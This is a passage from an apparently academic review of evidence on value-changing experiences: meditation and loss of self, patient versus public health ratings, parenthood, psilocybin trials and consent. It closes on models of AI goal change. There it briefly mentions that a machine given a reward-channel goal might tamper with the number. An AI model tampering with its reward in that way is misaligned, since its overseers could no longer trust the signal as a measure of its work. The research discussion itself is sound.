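Finnigan (2025), in *Self-related processing removal or revision?*, argues that no-self need not mean getting rid of every sense of self. On other interpretations, Buddhists can keep using ideas about themselves for practical purposes and replace the harmful ones. The mother who felt nothing for her children may then have lost something the Buddha never asked anyone to give up. That is plausible, but Buddhists would need to say beforehand which changes count as realising no-self. Otherwise they could call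 every happy case an insight and every unhappy one a misunderstanding, and no outcome could count against them.

### Recent studies of long-term practitioners

Research on more practised meditators gives a better picture than the survey of monastics. In *Training the embodied self in its impermanence*, Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) measured the magnetic fields of 38 meditators' brains during a test that paired death with the participant's own image. Earlier work had suggested that people's brains resist this pairing and treat death as something that happens to others. The researchers interpret the meditators' brain responses as acceptance. Those who showed more acceptance were also more likely to have had pleasant experiences of the self dissolving.

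A brain response in the first moments of seeing a picture is much harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire. But it isn't a direct measure of fear, and people who are less troubled by death may be more likely to take up this kind of meditation and stay with it.

*Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* summarises a related study of 46 long-term meditators, who had practised for an average of 3,832 hours. The study linked dissolving boundaries to more positive feelings than keeping them. This conflicts less with Lindahl and Britton's results than it seems to, because these meditators had come through years of practice, while Lindahl and Britton's participants had volunteered to discuss their difficulties with it. Results from a more general questionnaire fall in between. In *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Oneness Experience Scale*, the feeling that the ego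 had dissolved did not correlate significantly with any measure of well-being.

Even if experienced meditators fear death less, believing that there is no self may not be the reason. *Advanced Meditators’ Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life* (Mattiussi and Tressoldi, August 2026) reports interviews with 45 long-term meditators. The most common view, held by 40%, was that consciousness continues after death, and many based it on what they had experienced in meditation. Another 28.9% saw death as a natural process to accept without fear. Only 6.7% expected consciousness to stop, compared with 23% of the general population. Someone who expects to continue in some form has an obvious reason to be calm about death that doesn't depend on believing there is no self.

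Calm and generosity may not come together either. *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience* (Puvia, Simione and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 long-term meditators from the Sufi tradition of Islam with 31 people who didn't meditate, all in northern Iran. After a reminder of death, the Sufis reported less anxiety than the non-meditators, and thoughts of death came to them more readily. On a quick test of automatic attitudes, the non-meditators became relatively more favourable towards others, but the Sufis did not. The researchers see the non-meditators' shift as a defence against fear, which the Sufis didn't need. Even if that is right, it isn't evidence that the Sufis had become kinder. The researchers measured anxiety only after the reminder, so the Sufis may have been calmer from the start. Sufis also look forward to death as a reunion with God, so their calm isn't evidence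 for the Buddhist explanation in particular.

### Can a changed mind certify its own change?

Diego is certain of his insight, but he reached that certainty with a mind the experience had changed. An experience of having no self doesn't prove that there is none, just as losing feeling in a leg under local anaesthetic doesn't prove that the leg is gone. The ordinary feeling of being a self doesn't prove that one exists either. Whether people have lasting selves is a question for philosophers and scientists, and the answer is the same for Diego as for people who have never meditated.

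If the Buddhists are right that there never was a self, the experience can't have removed one. It changed how the meditator feels, what she notices and what she cares about, and some of that change may be a loss. The mother beside her body didn't need a lasting self to love her children, and for a year she couldn't feel that love. So a meditator may be right that she never had a self to lose and still not have answered a relative who asks where her affection went.

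Taylor's test of a transition gives some support to a meditator who can explain why her old view seemed so obvious, for instance by describing how memory works. It would help more if the explanation also made sense to people who haven't had the experience.

Meditators who move between the altered state of mind and their ordinary one give useful evidence. The woman who felt an immense freedom says that over the last year or two she has often forgotten it and has had to bring herself back. When she praises the experience from her ordinary state, her praise can't simply be a product of the altered one. She might remember the freedom as better than it was, and she has kept some of her new beliefs, but she comes closer than any parent to being able to return to her outlook before the change.

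How meditators behave is a better guide than how certain they are. If losing the self makes people less selfish, they should give away more money, or be more patient with a sick relative, when they don't think anyone is testing them. Nichols and colleagues call for studies of actual behaviour because giving away or keeping an imaginary dose of medicine has no real consequences. Generous conduct wouldn't prove that there is no self, since false beliefs can also make people kind, but it would show that the change had brought something the person could have valued beforehand.

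Other people can also report on a meditator's conduct. Nani, one of Wood and colleagues' interviewees, had thought meditation was for "new age vegan hippies" until she tried it after a break-up and found she was more patient with her children. Her best friend, who knew her as a sceptic, was shocked that she had taken it up at all. This is only limited evidence about her conduct, because Nani herself described the friend's reaction, and the reaction was to her meditating rather than to her patience. Researchers would learn more by asking the friend and the children separately.

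Agreement between traditions is weaker evidence than it looks. Zen Buddhists speak of a "Great death" and Sufis of annihilation, so people with different beliefs seem to have had similar experiences. But similar practices could affect brains in similar ways without revealing anything about selves. The conclusions people draw from their experiences differ much more. One of Wood and colleagues' interviewees was convinced afterward that her father's soul had survived his death, and another that humans have no soul. Both felt they had understood something, but at least one of them is wrong.

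Evidence from people who weren't seeking the change is especially valuable, because a meditator who has spent years hoping to lose the self has every reason to call it a success. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably favours people who kept meditating, and misses those who stopped after a bad experience or found no meaning in it. Trials of psychedelic drugs can help, since some participants lose their sense of self without any Buddhist training. Courses in mindfulness, a form of meditation taught mainly for health, could help too. People usually take these courses for stress or pain, but Lindahl and Britton quote a book often given to participants that tells them they "are definitely not" their bodies. Researchers could follow everyone who enrols, including those who drop out, and ask the people each participant lives with how that participant has changed.

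## Surveys and follow-up studies of people before and after

Most of the meditators had either sought a change or volunteered to talk about one. Surveys can reach ordinary parents, patients and migrants in larger numbers, and some are given both before and after the change. But people's answers can differ before and after an experience even when their values haven't changed.

### What can look like a change of values

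The cheapest method is to compare different people at the same time, for example mothers and childless women. If the mothers care less about status, the difference may have existed before they had children. Ellwood (2021), in *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals*, describes a study that followed women over several years and found that those who became mothers already cared less about status before their first child was born. Researchers call this *selection*. Lindström, Guetto and Vignoli (2026), in *Value Change and the New Wave of Fertility Postponement in Western Europe*, examine whether changing values help explain why women are having children later. If they do, values affect who becomes a parent, and a comparison of mothers with childless women can't separate this from the effects of motherhood.

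Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same people before and after. But those people also age in the meantime, so the researchers need a comparison group who aged without having the experience. Some participants also drop out, and those who are doing badly may drop out first.

When nobody asked people beforehand, researchers have to rely on memory. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* compared what women had said about their health at the start of a trial with what they later remembered. On seven of ten scales, the women remembered being worse off than they had reported. They had scored their ability to carry out everyday roles at about 72 out of 100, but remembered it as about 41. Recall was more accurate in *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures*, where patients who had a hip or knee replaced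 remembered their earlier health almost as they had described it at the time.

People may also start using the rating scale differently. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) point out in *It must be awful for them* that someone who rates a health condition has to interpret the scale as well as judge the condition. The same is true of rating values. Suppose a woman rates the importance of her friends 6 out of 7. Then she has a child, who matters so much more to her than anything else that she reserves the 7 for him and lowers her friends to 4. She might still give up as much for her friends as before. This is a practical version of the difficulty Pettigrew faces when he tries to put a person's earlier and later utilities on one scale.

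### Dialysis patients and the healthy people who pity them

People whose kidneys have failed often spend about nine hours a week attached to a dialysis machine that cleans their blood. In a 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed it would be 0.39. The healthy people may have been too pessimistic, or the patients may have reported being better off than they felt.

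To find out, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave handheld computers to 49 patients and to 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, the device beeped at random moments during the day and asked how the person had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The participants also estimated their average mood in several situations:

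| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| The same week as they remembered it | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference in measured mood between the dialysis patients and the healthy people was too small to distinguish from chance. The healthy people thought that dialysis would make them unhappy on average, but the patients were mostly in a good mood. The patients were also wrong about how they would have felt if they had never been ill. They thought they would have been much happier, but the healthy people weren't that happy.

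Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and cheerful people may be more willing to carry a beeping computer. But patients who declined gave their typical mood an average of 0.74, so this probably doesn't explain the result. Riis and colleagues couldn't rule out that patients used the scale differently, calling "very pleasant" what a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". They doubted it, because in their other research the gap between patients and healthy people had persisted on scales that don't allow such a shift.

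The study is better evidence about mood than about values. A healthy person might fear dialysis because it would limit her work or independence, and Riis and colleagues acknowledge that people care about such things apart from how they feel. The good moods of dialysis patients don't show that she is wrong to care about her work or independence.

Patients don't always rate their condition higher than other people do, so it would be wrong to assume that outsiders always exaggerate how bad a condition is, or that people can get used to anything. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that people with chronic pain rate life with pain lower than people without it do. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* compared ratings of mild and severe forms of this bowel disease. Patients rated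 the severe form higher than the public did (0.73 against 0.65), but the two groups gave the mild form almost the same rating (0.87 and 0.88).

### Patients who have lived both ways

A person with a colostomy has an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse the operation, so researchers can study people who made the change and then went back, which they can't do with parents.

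For *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), researchers surveyed 195 colostomy patients, of whom 100 had had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public. They used a method called the *time trade-off*, which asks how much of your life you would give up to live the rest of it in full health. If you think ten years with a colostomy are worth as much as eight years without one, your rating is 0.8. Jeong and Cairns (2016), in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, list the average scores:

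| Group | Rating of life with a colostomy |
|---|---|
| People who had one | 0.84 |
| People who used to have one | 0.64 |
| Members of the public | 0.63 |

The former patients had lived with a colostomy, but they rated it almost exactly as people who had never had one did. The current patients had also lived both with and without a colostomy, yet their ratings differed from the former patients' by 0.20. The two groups were distinguished by whether they had a colostomy when the researchers asked. A parent who says "I have lived both ways, so I know" therefore has a weaker argument than it seems.

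The researchers suspect that the former patients misremembered their experience and relied instead on a theory about what a colostomy does to people. Another possible explanation is that the former patients had all had reversible colostomies, and people may adapt less well to something they expect to end.

Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues found some evidence of this in *Happily Hopeless* (2009). They followed 71 people who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, which was permanent for 30 of them. Between one week and six months after leaving hospital, average life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 out of 7 among the permanent patients and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those who hoped for a reversal. Symptoms bothered the two groups about equally. Only 33 people gave usable answers at both the start and the end, so the figures are rough. But if the effect is real, some former patients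 may have rated their colostomies low because they correctly remembered never getting used to them.

Patients with permanent colostomies end up more satisfied than patients with temporary ones, but hardly anyone would ask a surgeon for a permanent colostomy for that reason. Contentment is therefore no better a guide here than in Paul's lobotomy example. Parenthood is also permanent, so the colostomy result gives some support to comparing parents with Aesop's fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

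In *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients*, Nir Eyal uses the colostomy case to argue that former patients can help correct the ratings of current ones. His correction is a ratio, which can also be applied to similar conditions. If people with such a condition rated it at 0.90, the colostomy figures would reduce this to

0.90 × (0.64 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.69

Menzel (2020), in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, objects that former patients have biases of their own. Their relief at being cured may make them forget how well they had adapted. They also chose to have the treatment, and people like to think they chose well. Menzel says that preferring their ratings makes sense only if a later judgment is better than an earlier one, which he doesn't find obvious here. He also says the correction makes no sense for incurable conditions, because nobody will look back on them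 after recovering.

Menzel seems right that having the later standpoint isn't enough. The colostomy patients went through two changes, so a rule of trusting whoever changed most recently would favor current patients after the first operation and former patients after the second.

### How much values change at work and at home

Pettigrew assumes, in the example of Aneri, that police training would make her more of a conformist. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) tested a similar assumption in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. They asked trainees in an English police force how important various values were to them, first in the second week of training and again nine months later, after they had worked alongside experienced officers. Thirty-nine people answered both times.

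In their second week, the trainees already valued conformity and power more, and independence less, than other Britons of their age. Nine months later, none of these values had changed significantly. So police officers may be conformists mainly because conformists join the police. The study doesn't show how joining would affect Aneri, who likes having a say over her work, because people like her seem less likely to join. Similarly, a woman who doubts that she wants children can't assume she would react to motherhood like women who always wanted children.

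Individuals can also change a lot while their average stays the same. The trainees' average for security was roughly stable, but how much each trainee valued it in the second week hardly predicted how much they valued it nine months later. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to the others. Bardi and colleagues suggest that security became more important to some trainees and less important to others. Inconsistent answers to a short questionnaire could also explain part of the weak correlation.

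Bardi and colleagues also studied psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In every group, people's values already suited their new life early on. The migrants' values changed most clearly towards those of the new setting. Their work, friends, language and home had all changed, whereas a trainee who values independence can still enjoy it at weekends.

Parenthood also changes most of a person's day. Lönnqvist and colleagues (2018) report in *Value change in men and women entering parenthood* that new mothers' priorities shift towards *conservation* values, which are security, conformity and tradition. In British surveys that follow the same people for years, women's views on gender roles also become more traditional on average after a first child, but men's do not. Parents of both sexes who held progressive views beforehand shift substantially, while more conservative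 parents hardly change. However, the study that Ellwood describes found that people's major life goals stayed fairly stable when they became parents.

These changes look smaller than the replacement of core preferences that Paul describes, but the questionnaires may be too broad to detect such a replacement. A woman might rate "security" at 6 both before and after having a child, but be thinking of her savings the first time and her son's safety the second. The scoring can also create small apparent changes. Bardi and colleagues subtract each person's average rating from all of her ratings to correct for people who rate everything highly. If a mother raises her rating of one of ten equally weighted values by 2 points, her average rises by 0.2, so her scores for the other nine fall by 0.2 even though she values them as much as before.

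The size of the change in values matters for the decision. Suppose a woman rates her options on a fixed ten-point scale, and no rating would shift by more than 0.5. She now gives childlessness 6 and parenthood 5.8, so she stays childless. In the worst case, the values she would have had as a mother put childlessness at 5.5 and parenthood at 6.3. By those values she has lost 0.8, and the loss can never exceed 1, which is twice the largest possible shift. So if most changes are small, it usually won't matter much which standpoint she uses. The hard cases are people whose values change a great deal, and we can learn little about them from averages.

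### What figures on parental regret leave out

About 7–8% of American and German parents say they regret having children. They are a small minority, but most people probably know one of them.

But some parents won't admit to regret, even in an anonymous survey, and others may report it only because they're having a bad day. The question is also ambiguous, because someone like Harman's fourteen-year-old could honestly say she regrets the decision to have a child without regretting the child.

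Selection affects these figures too. Imagine, with invented numbers, 900 women who are eager to have children and 100 who have doubts. All the eager women become mothers and 5% of them regret it, which is 45 women. Half of the doubtful women become mothers and 30% of those regret it, which is 15. The survey would then find

(45 + 15) ÷ 950 ≈ 6%

A woman unsure about having children who took this figure as her own risk would underestimate it by a factor of five. Researchers could give her a better figure by asking people who don't yet have children how much they want them, and then asking the same people about regret years later.

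### Predicting one's own change

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 about their personality, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a good deal but would change relatively little. If they are wrong about this, a childless woman's prediction that "I would never become like that" deserves some scepticism.

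The researchers compared one group's predictions with another group's memories, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, the researchers could check the memories against a study that had measured the same people twice, about ten years apart, but they had no such check for values.

Someone can also expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a man rates adventure at 5 today and thinks he is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 7 in ten years. His best single guess is 5, so the questionnaire would record that he expects no change, even though he is sure his rating will change by 2 points.

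A better test compares people's predictions with what later happens to them. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* made this comparison for 44 patients with spinal cord injuries. The patients expected their rating of their own health to rise by 0.16 between the first interview and the third, but it rose by only 0.06. Ratings of health are not values, and these patients had a strong reason to hope, but the result suggests that people don't underestimate every kind of change.

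Other researchers study how people decide when they do expect to change. In *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger describes work she published with three colleagues in 2024. They collected accounts of major decisions from books, blogs and news articles. Some people choose as the person they are now. Others take the viewpoint of someone they hope to become. The Iranian judo champion Saeid Mollaei, for example, thought of his dream of an Olympic title when he was expected to withdraw rather than face an Israeli opponent. Others imagine looking back in old age and choose the option that avoids the worst regret about something they didn't do.

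Hechtlinger and her colleagues picked these accounts because they illustrated the strategies well, so the accounts don't show how common each strategy is. In a later study, she found that people often use simpler strategies for themselves than they recommend to others. It isn't clear which strategies are better, because a friend giving advice has time to be thorough but doesn't have to live with the result.

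### Changes at festivals

Researchers are rarely present when somebody's values change. Yudkin and colleagues (2022) came close by working at multi-day events such as the Burning Man festival in Nevada, an approach that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls "lab-in-the-field". They questioned people before, during and after these events, and some of them again six months later.

Many said the event had transformed them and that they felt more connected to all human beings. People who had been there longer felt moral concern for a wider circle of people and other beings. Six months later, many still described the experience as transformative. But their measured generosity was high from the start and didn't rise during the events.

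That last result is a reason for caution, because people who feel closer to all of humanity might be expected to give more away, although those who were already generous had less room to improve. People also choose to go to festivals, often hoping to be transformed, and those who stay all week may differ from those who leave early. Self-reports can show that people *feel* transformed and that the feeling lasts, but, as with the meditators, their behaviour at home would be better evidence of changed priorities.

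### Whose rating to use

Health services have to settle the disagreement between patients and the public because they use such ratings to decide what to pay for. They calculate *quality-adjusted life years* by multiplying the years of life a treatment provides by the quality of those years. Kahneman (2008) notes that Britain and most other countries ask the public for the ratings. He thinks that when sighted people compare blindness with perfect health, their answers measure fear. *Making Everyone’s Preferences Count* adds that standard methods can undervalue the lives of people with chronic illnesses because they don't allow for adaptation.

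Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, discuss the choice between *decision utility*, the value that people's choices reveal, and *experience utility*, how good their lives feel as they live them. The two measures differ when a healthy person would pay a lot to avoid dialysis but would be about as happy on it as before.

The value assigned to a treatment can depend on whether current or former colostomy patients rate the condition. Suppose a committee can pay either to reverse one patient's colostomy or to save the life of another, who will then have a permanent colostomy. Each patient would live for ten more years. With the current patients' rating of 0.84, the reversal is worth 10 × (1 − 0.84) = 1.6 quality-adjusted years, and saving the life is worth 10 × 0.84 = 8.4. With the former patients' rating of 0.64, the reversal is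 worth 3.6 and saving the life is worth 6.4.

Current patients' ratings therefore strengthen the case for saving people who will live with a colostomy and weaken the case for curing them. Former patients' ratings do the opposite, so the committee can't choose between them by asking which is kinder to patients. Larger surveys could measure both ratings more precisely, and better follow-up studies could show how much of the gap comes from faulty memory. If a gap remained, the committee would still have to decide whether to value life with a colostomy as current patients do or as former patients do.

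## Controlled experiments on changed values and on how people judge them

Police trainees, parents and festival-goers mostly choose their experiences, and whatever led them to choose may also explain how they differ from other people afterwards. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who has the experience, so that the groups should differ beforehand only by chance.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to have a baby or lose a spouse, though governments occasionally do something similar, as when the United States used a lottery to decide which young men to draft for Vietnam. Drugs can be assigned at random, so most of the controlled evidence on changed values comes from psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Other experiments study how people make life-changing choices or judge someone who has changed, without trying to change the participants themselves.

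### The 2006 psilocybin trial

In 2006, the psychopharmacologist Roland Griffiths and others at Johns Hopkins University published a trial with 36 adults who regularly took part in religious or spiritual activities and had never taken a hallucinogen. Thirty of them took a high dose of psilocybin (30 mg per 70 kg of body weight) in one session and methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, in another. Half took psilocybin first. The other six took methylphenidate twice and then psilocybin, which helped hide the design from everyone involved.

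Two months later, 67% of the volunteers who answered a questionnaire rated the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives, and some compared it to the birth of a first child. The researchers also telephoned friends, relatives and colleagues, who rated each volunteer on 11 qualities, such as patience and compassion. The studies of meditators had no such check. Total scores rose by an average of 2.4 points after psilocybin and hardly changed after methylphenidate. The scale covers 99 points, so the effect was small. Some observers may also have heard about the session from the volunteer.

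Standard questionnaires on personality and general mood showed no effect. The follow-up, *Mystical-type experiences occasioned by psilocybin mediate the attribution of personal meaning* (2008), reports that after 14 months 64% of the volunteers still said the session had increased their well-being or life satisfaction. But among the measures of personality, mood, quality of life and spirituality, only scores on a scale of mystical experience differed from those before the trial. The questionnaires may have been too broad to detect what had changed, or the volunteers may have assumed that such an intense experience must have changed them.

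Eleven of the 36 participants felt strong or extreme fear during the psilocybin session. Two compared it to being in a war and three never wanted to go through anything like it again, but none of the participants said it had made their life worse.

### Newer trials of values and beliefs

Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, analysed a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers took 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg or a starch placebo. Afterwards, the volunteers rated how much their concerns had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). These were the averages on day 85:

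| Concern | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of life | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Self-acceptance | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Concern with worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Religiousness | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

Both psilocybin groups reported clearly more change than the placebo group on the first three. On worldly achievement, only the 10 mg group did.

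These ratings rely on the volunteers' memory of how they had changed, since the researchers hadn't asked the same questions before the session. They gave questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility before and after, and the groups didn't differ on those. The volunteers said they cared more about other people, but their answers to questions about caring hadn't changed. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge that this casts doubt on the scale they used to measure changed values. The company that makes the drug paid for the trial.

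Clergy are an interesting group to study because their work depends on their beliefs. Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy*, randomly assigned 29 clergy from several religions to take psilocybin either soon or after a wait of at least six months. Each was to have two sessions, the first at 20 mg and the second at 20 or 30 mg per 70 kg of body weight. Six months after screening, those who had taken psilocybin reported more positive changes in their religious practice and in their effectiveness as leaders than those still waiting. Sixteen months after the second session, 79% of the 24 who completed both sessions said the experience had benefited their prayer or other religious practice. By then the waiting group had also taken psilocybin, so there was no longer a control group.

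A Johns Hopkins audit found that two of the study's funders had also worked on it, and that one of them had led the analysis of what participants said in their own words. It also found that the researchers had not told the university's ethics board about the funding. One funder was the successor to a charity that aimed to give more people direct experience of the sacred. These facts are a good reason for another team to repeat the study, though they don't show that the clergy's answers were false.

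Psilocybin may also change what people think the world is made of. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed 866 people planning to attend a psychedelic ceremony, but the main comparison over time included only 122 of them. On average, these 122 people moved away from the view that everything is physical, and the shift lasted at least six months.

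The same researchers then looked at a trial with 59 depressed patients. One group took two 25 mg doses of psilocybin, and the other took a common antidepressant daily for six weeks plus two tiny doses of psilocybin. Beliefs shifted more in the psilocybin group (p = 0.041), but the test was one-sided, meaning it counted only a shift in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. A 2024 commentary on *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* mentions a later study by Nayak and colleagues that followed people over time and found little or no change in such beliefs.

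### Knowing which drug one took

A placebo only works as a comparison if people can't tell whether they took it, and people who hallucinate for hours know that they didn't. Methylphenidate is a better comparison because it also has noticeable effects. Even so, both staff members who supervised the 2006 trial correctly identified the drug in 77% of sessions. The clergy in the waiting group knew that they had taken nothing.

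Whether volunteers know they have taken the drug matters because they often expect it to change them. Schmid and Liechti (2018), in *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, point out that staff in the 2006 trial told volunteers beforehand that psilocybin could increase their awareness and insight. In the King's College London trial that Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues analysed, 37% of the volunteers had taken psilocybin before and probably had views about what it does.

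Expectation can change people as well as the answers they give. A woman who becomes more patient because she expected to has still become more patient, but she would be wrong to credit the drug or an insight it gave her.

Random assignment also doesn't show which part of the experience matters. *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* (Smigielski, Kometer and colleagues, 2019) found that people at a meditation retreat who had lost their sense of a boundary around the self reported more change four months later. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues found something similar for feelings of bliss and unity. But the researchers assigned the drug, not the feelings, and people prone to such feelings may also be prone to reporting change. So these trials don't show that losing the sense of self, as some meditators do, changes a person's values.

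### Consent to a change of outlook

Patients can give informed consent to a treatment only if they understand what it would mean for them. In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) argues that patients can't have this understanding when a treatment may change their values in ways they can't grasp beforehand. They have to take a leap of faith about who they will be afterwards, so Jacobs concludes that they can't give informed consent to the change in their values.

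In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger (2024) replies that patients often know enough to consent, because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the therapy is an effective way to do so. This is a good answer for someone with severe depression, but it doesn't cover healthy volunteers or contented clergy. A minister who stopped believing in her church's God after a session could lose her job and many of her friends.

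Jacobs probably sets too high a standard for consent. People agree to major surgery without knowing what the recovery will feel like, and a doctor only has to describe it and say how often it goes badly. A therapist could likewise tell a patient that she may become less sure that everything is physical, or less interested in her career. The patient can judge those possibilities by her current values. Timmermann and colleagues think researchers and clinics may have a duty to mention changes of belief.

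Nobody can yet say how likely such changes are. *Navigating groundlessness* (2025), an interview study of people whose experiences left them in existential distress, cites a survey in which half of those who had been atheists before taking DMT, another psychedelic, said they no longer were. People with a dramatic story are more likely to answer such a survey, so a patient can't use it to estimate her own chances. A 2025 review, *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, lists unpredictable long-term personal change among the obstacles to informing patients properly.

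Patients also need to know who will be with them, because psychedelics make people more suggestible. In the ceremonies that Timmermann and colleagues studied, beliefs shifted more in people who had felt emotionally in step with the group, though this depended on how readily they usually went along with their peers. A therapist who hoped that patients would find God, and didn't tell them so, would be acting rather like the cult recruit's hosts. Even if the patients were glad afterwards, that wouldn't excuse it.

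### Experiments on how people choose

Paul says that people want to make life-changing choices authentically, and some evidence supports this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2022 study by Oktar and Lombrozo in which participants imagined choosing between a partner who was the better match on paper and one they had a better feeling about. They strongly preferred the second. In general, they favoured intuition over deliberation when a choice seemed to involve being true to oneself.

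People also tend to give a feature more weight when it is easy to evaluate. In an experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, people who saw only one dictionary offered more for it if it was intact and had 10,000 entries than if it had a torn cover and 20,000 entries. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who saw both offered more for the bigger one.

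In *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions*, Zoh, Paul and Crockett (2024) apply this idea to life-changing choices. They argue that what a new life would feel like is hard to evaluate, so people may neglect it even if they care about it a great deal.

In an invented example, a man thinking of moving abroad rates the salary there 8 and what living there would be like 2. He rates the same features of staying at home 5 and 6. If both features matter equally to him, staying wins by 5.5 to 5. But if he gives the salary a weight of 0.8 because salaries are easy to compare, moving wins by 6.8 to 5.2. (Paul would add that the man can't justify the 2.) So people who rarely mention what an outcome would feel like may still care about it, contrary to what some of Paul's critics suppose.

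Ongchoco and colleagues (2024), in *When new experience leads to new knowledge*, built a computer model to distinguish a new kind of experience from more of the same. A simulated agent first learned to navigate a two-dimensional world, then was moved to either a larger two-dimensional world or a three-dimensional one. Its old knowledge helped it learn the larger two-dimensional world, but it more or less had to start again in three dimensions. The researchers propose this loss of useful knowledge as the sign that an experience is epistemically transformative.

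A yellow grape would fail this test, because someone who has eaten green and red grapes can make a good guess about how it tastes. For parenthood, a study could test whether people who brought up younger siblings adjust to a first baby faster than people who didn't. That would show whether earlier experience helps with caring for a baby, though someone can be good at settling a baby and still be astonished by what having her own is like.

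### What observers count as the real person

*The Essential Moral Self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider most essential to who someone is. Moral traits mattered most. Memories also mattered, especially emotional and autobiographical ones, while perception mattered about as little as physical traits. Many people would therefore probably understand Parfit's Russian when he says that he would cease to exist without his ideals.

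According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Molouki and colleagues (2020) also found that people regard a change as more drastic if it is undesirable, partly because they expect to change for the better. This is a problem for the argument that a change is bad because it replaces the person. If observers speak of a "different person" partly because they dislike the change, they can't use the replacement as a separate reason for disliking it.

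*Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014) found that observers are more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour that is good by their own values. For example, when a religious man is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong, liberals tend to find his true self in the attraction, while conservatives are more inclined to find it in the belief. The paper also showed that people weren't simply treating feelings as deeper than beliefs, or the reverse.

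This weakens a common way of choosing between the earlier and later standpoints. A friend who says that a convert "isn't herself any more" may only be saying that he preferred her old values, though he seems to be reporting a fact about her. Her new friends may say that she has finally become herself because they prefer her new values.

One can reply that a judgment may depend on values and still be correct. If cruelty really is worse than kindness, someone who treats a cruel man's rare kindness as the best guide to what he could be may be seeing something important. A psychiatrist who says a manic patient isn't himself also relies on a view about what is good for people, and is often right. The experiments explain where these intuitions come from, but they don't show that the values behind them are mistaken.

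That is a fair reply, but it shifts the argument from the true self to the values. Talk of the true self does little harm when everyone involved agrees about the values, as they usually do about mania. But it can't settle a disagreement about values, because each side will use its own values to decide what the true self is.

A philosopher can partly control for this by keeping an example's structure and reversing what the person values, as Burri did when she replaced Fernando's charity with Fernanda's portraits. If readers side with Fernando's earlier self but not Fernanda's, they are responding to the charity and not to the fact that the earlier self made the decision.

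## Mathematical models of machines whose goals, or whose users, change

Someone who builds a machine has to specify which values it will act on, so they can't leave the choice between an earlier and a later standpoint to intuition. Computer scientists have worked out what follows from different choices for machines whose own goals can change and for machines that serve people whose values change. The machines and people in these models are far simpler than real ones, but every assumption is explicit, so anyone can check whether a model contains a reason to prefer one standpoint or has that preference built in.

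### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

Suppose a machine has to keep part of a room at a steady temperature. Its programmers, thinking of classical physics, defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so it can no longer determine what its goal requires. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's *ontology* is the kinds of things that exist in its model.

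Programmers could avoid the crisis by giving the machine a goal about its own sensors, such as maximizing the number on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this because the number only stands in for what the programmers want, and the machine might tamper with it.

His own method keeps the old goal and translates it. For each state in the new model, a table φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states r:

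U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r)

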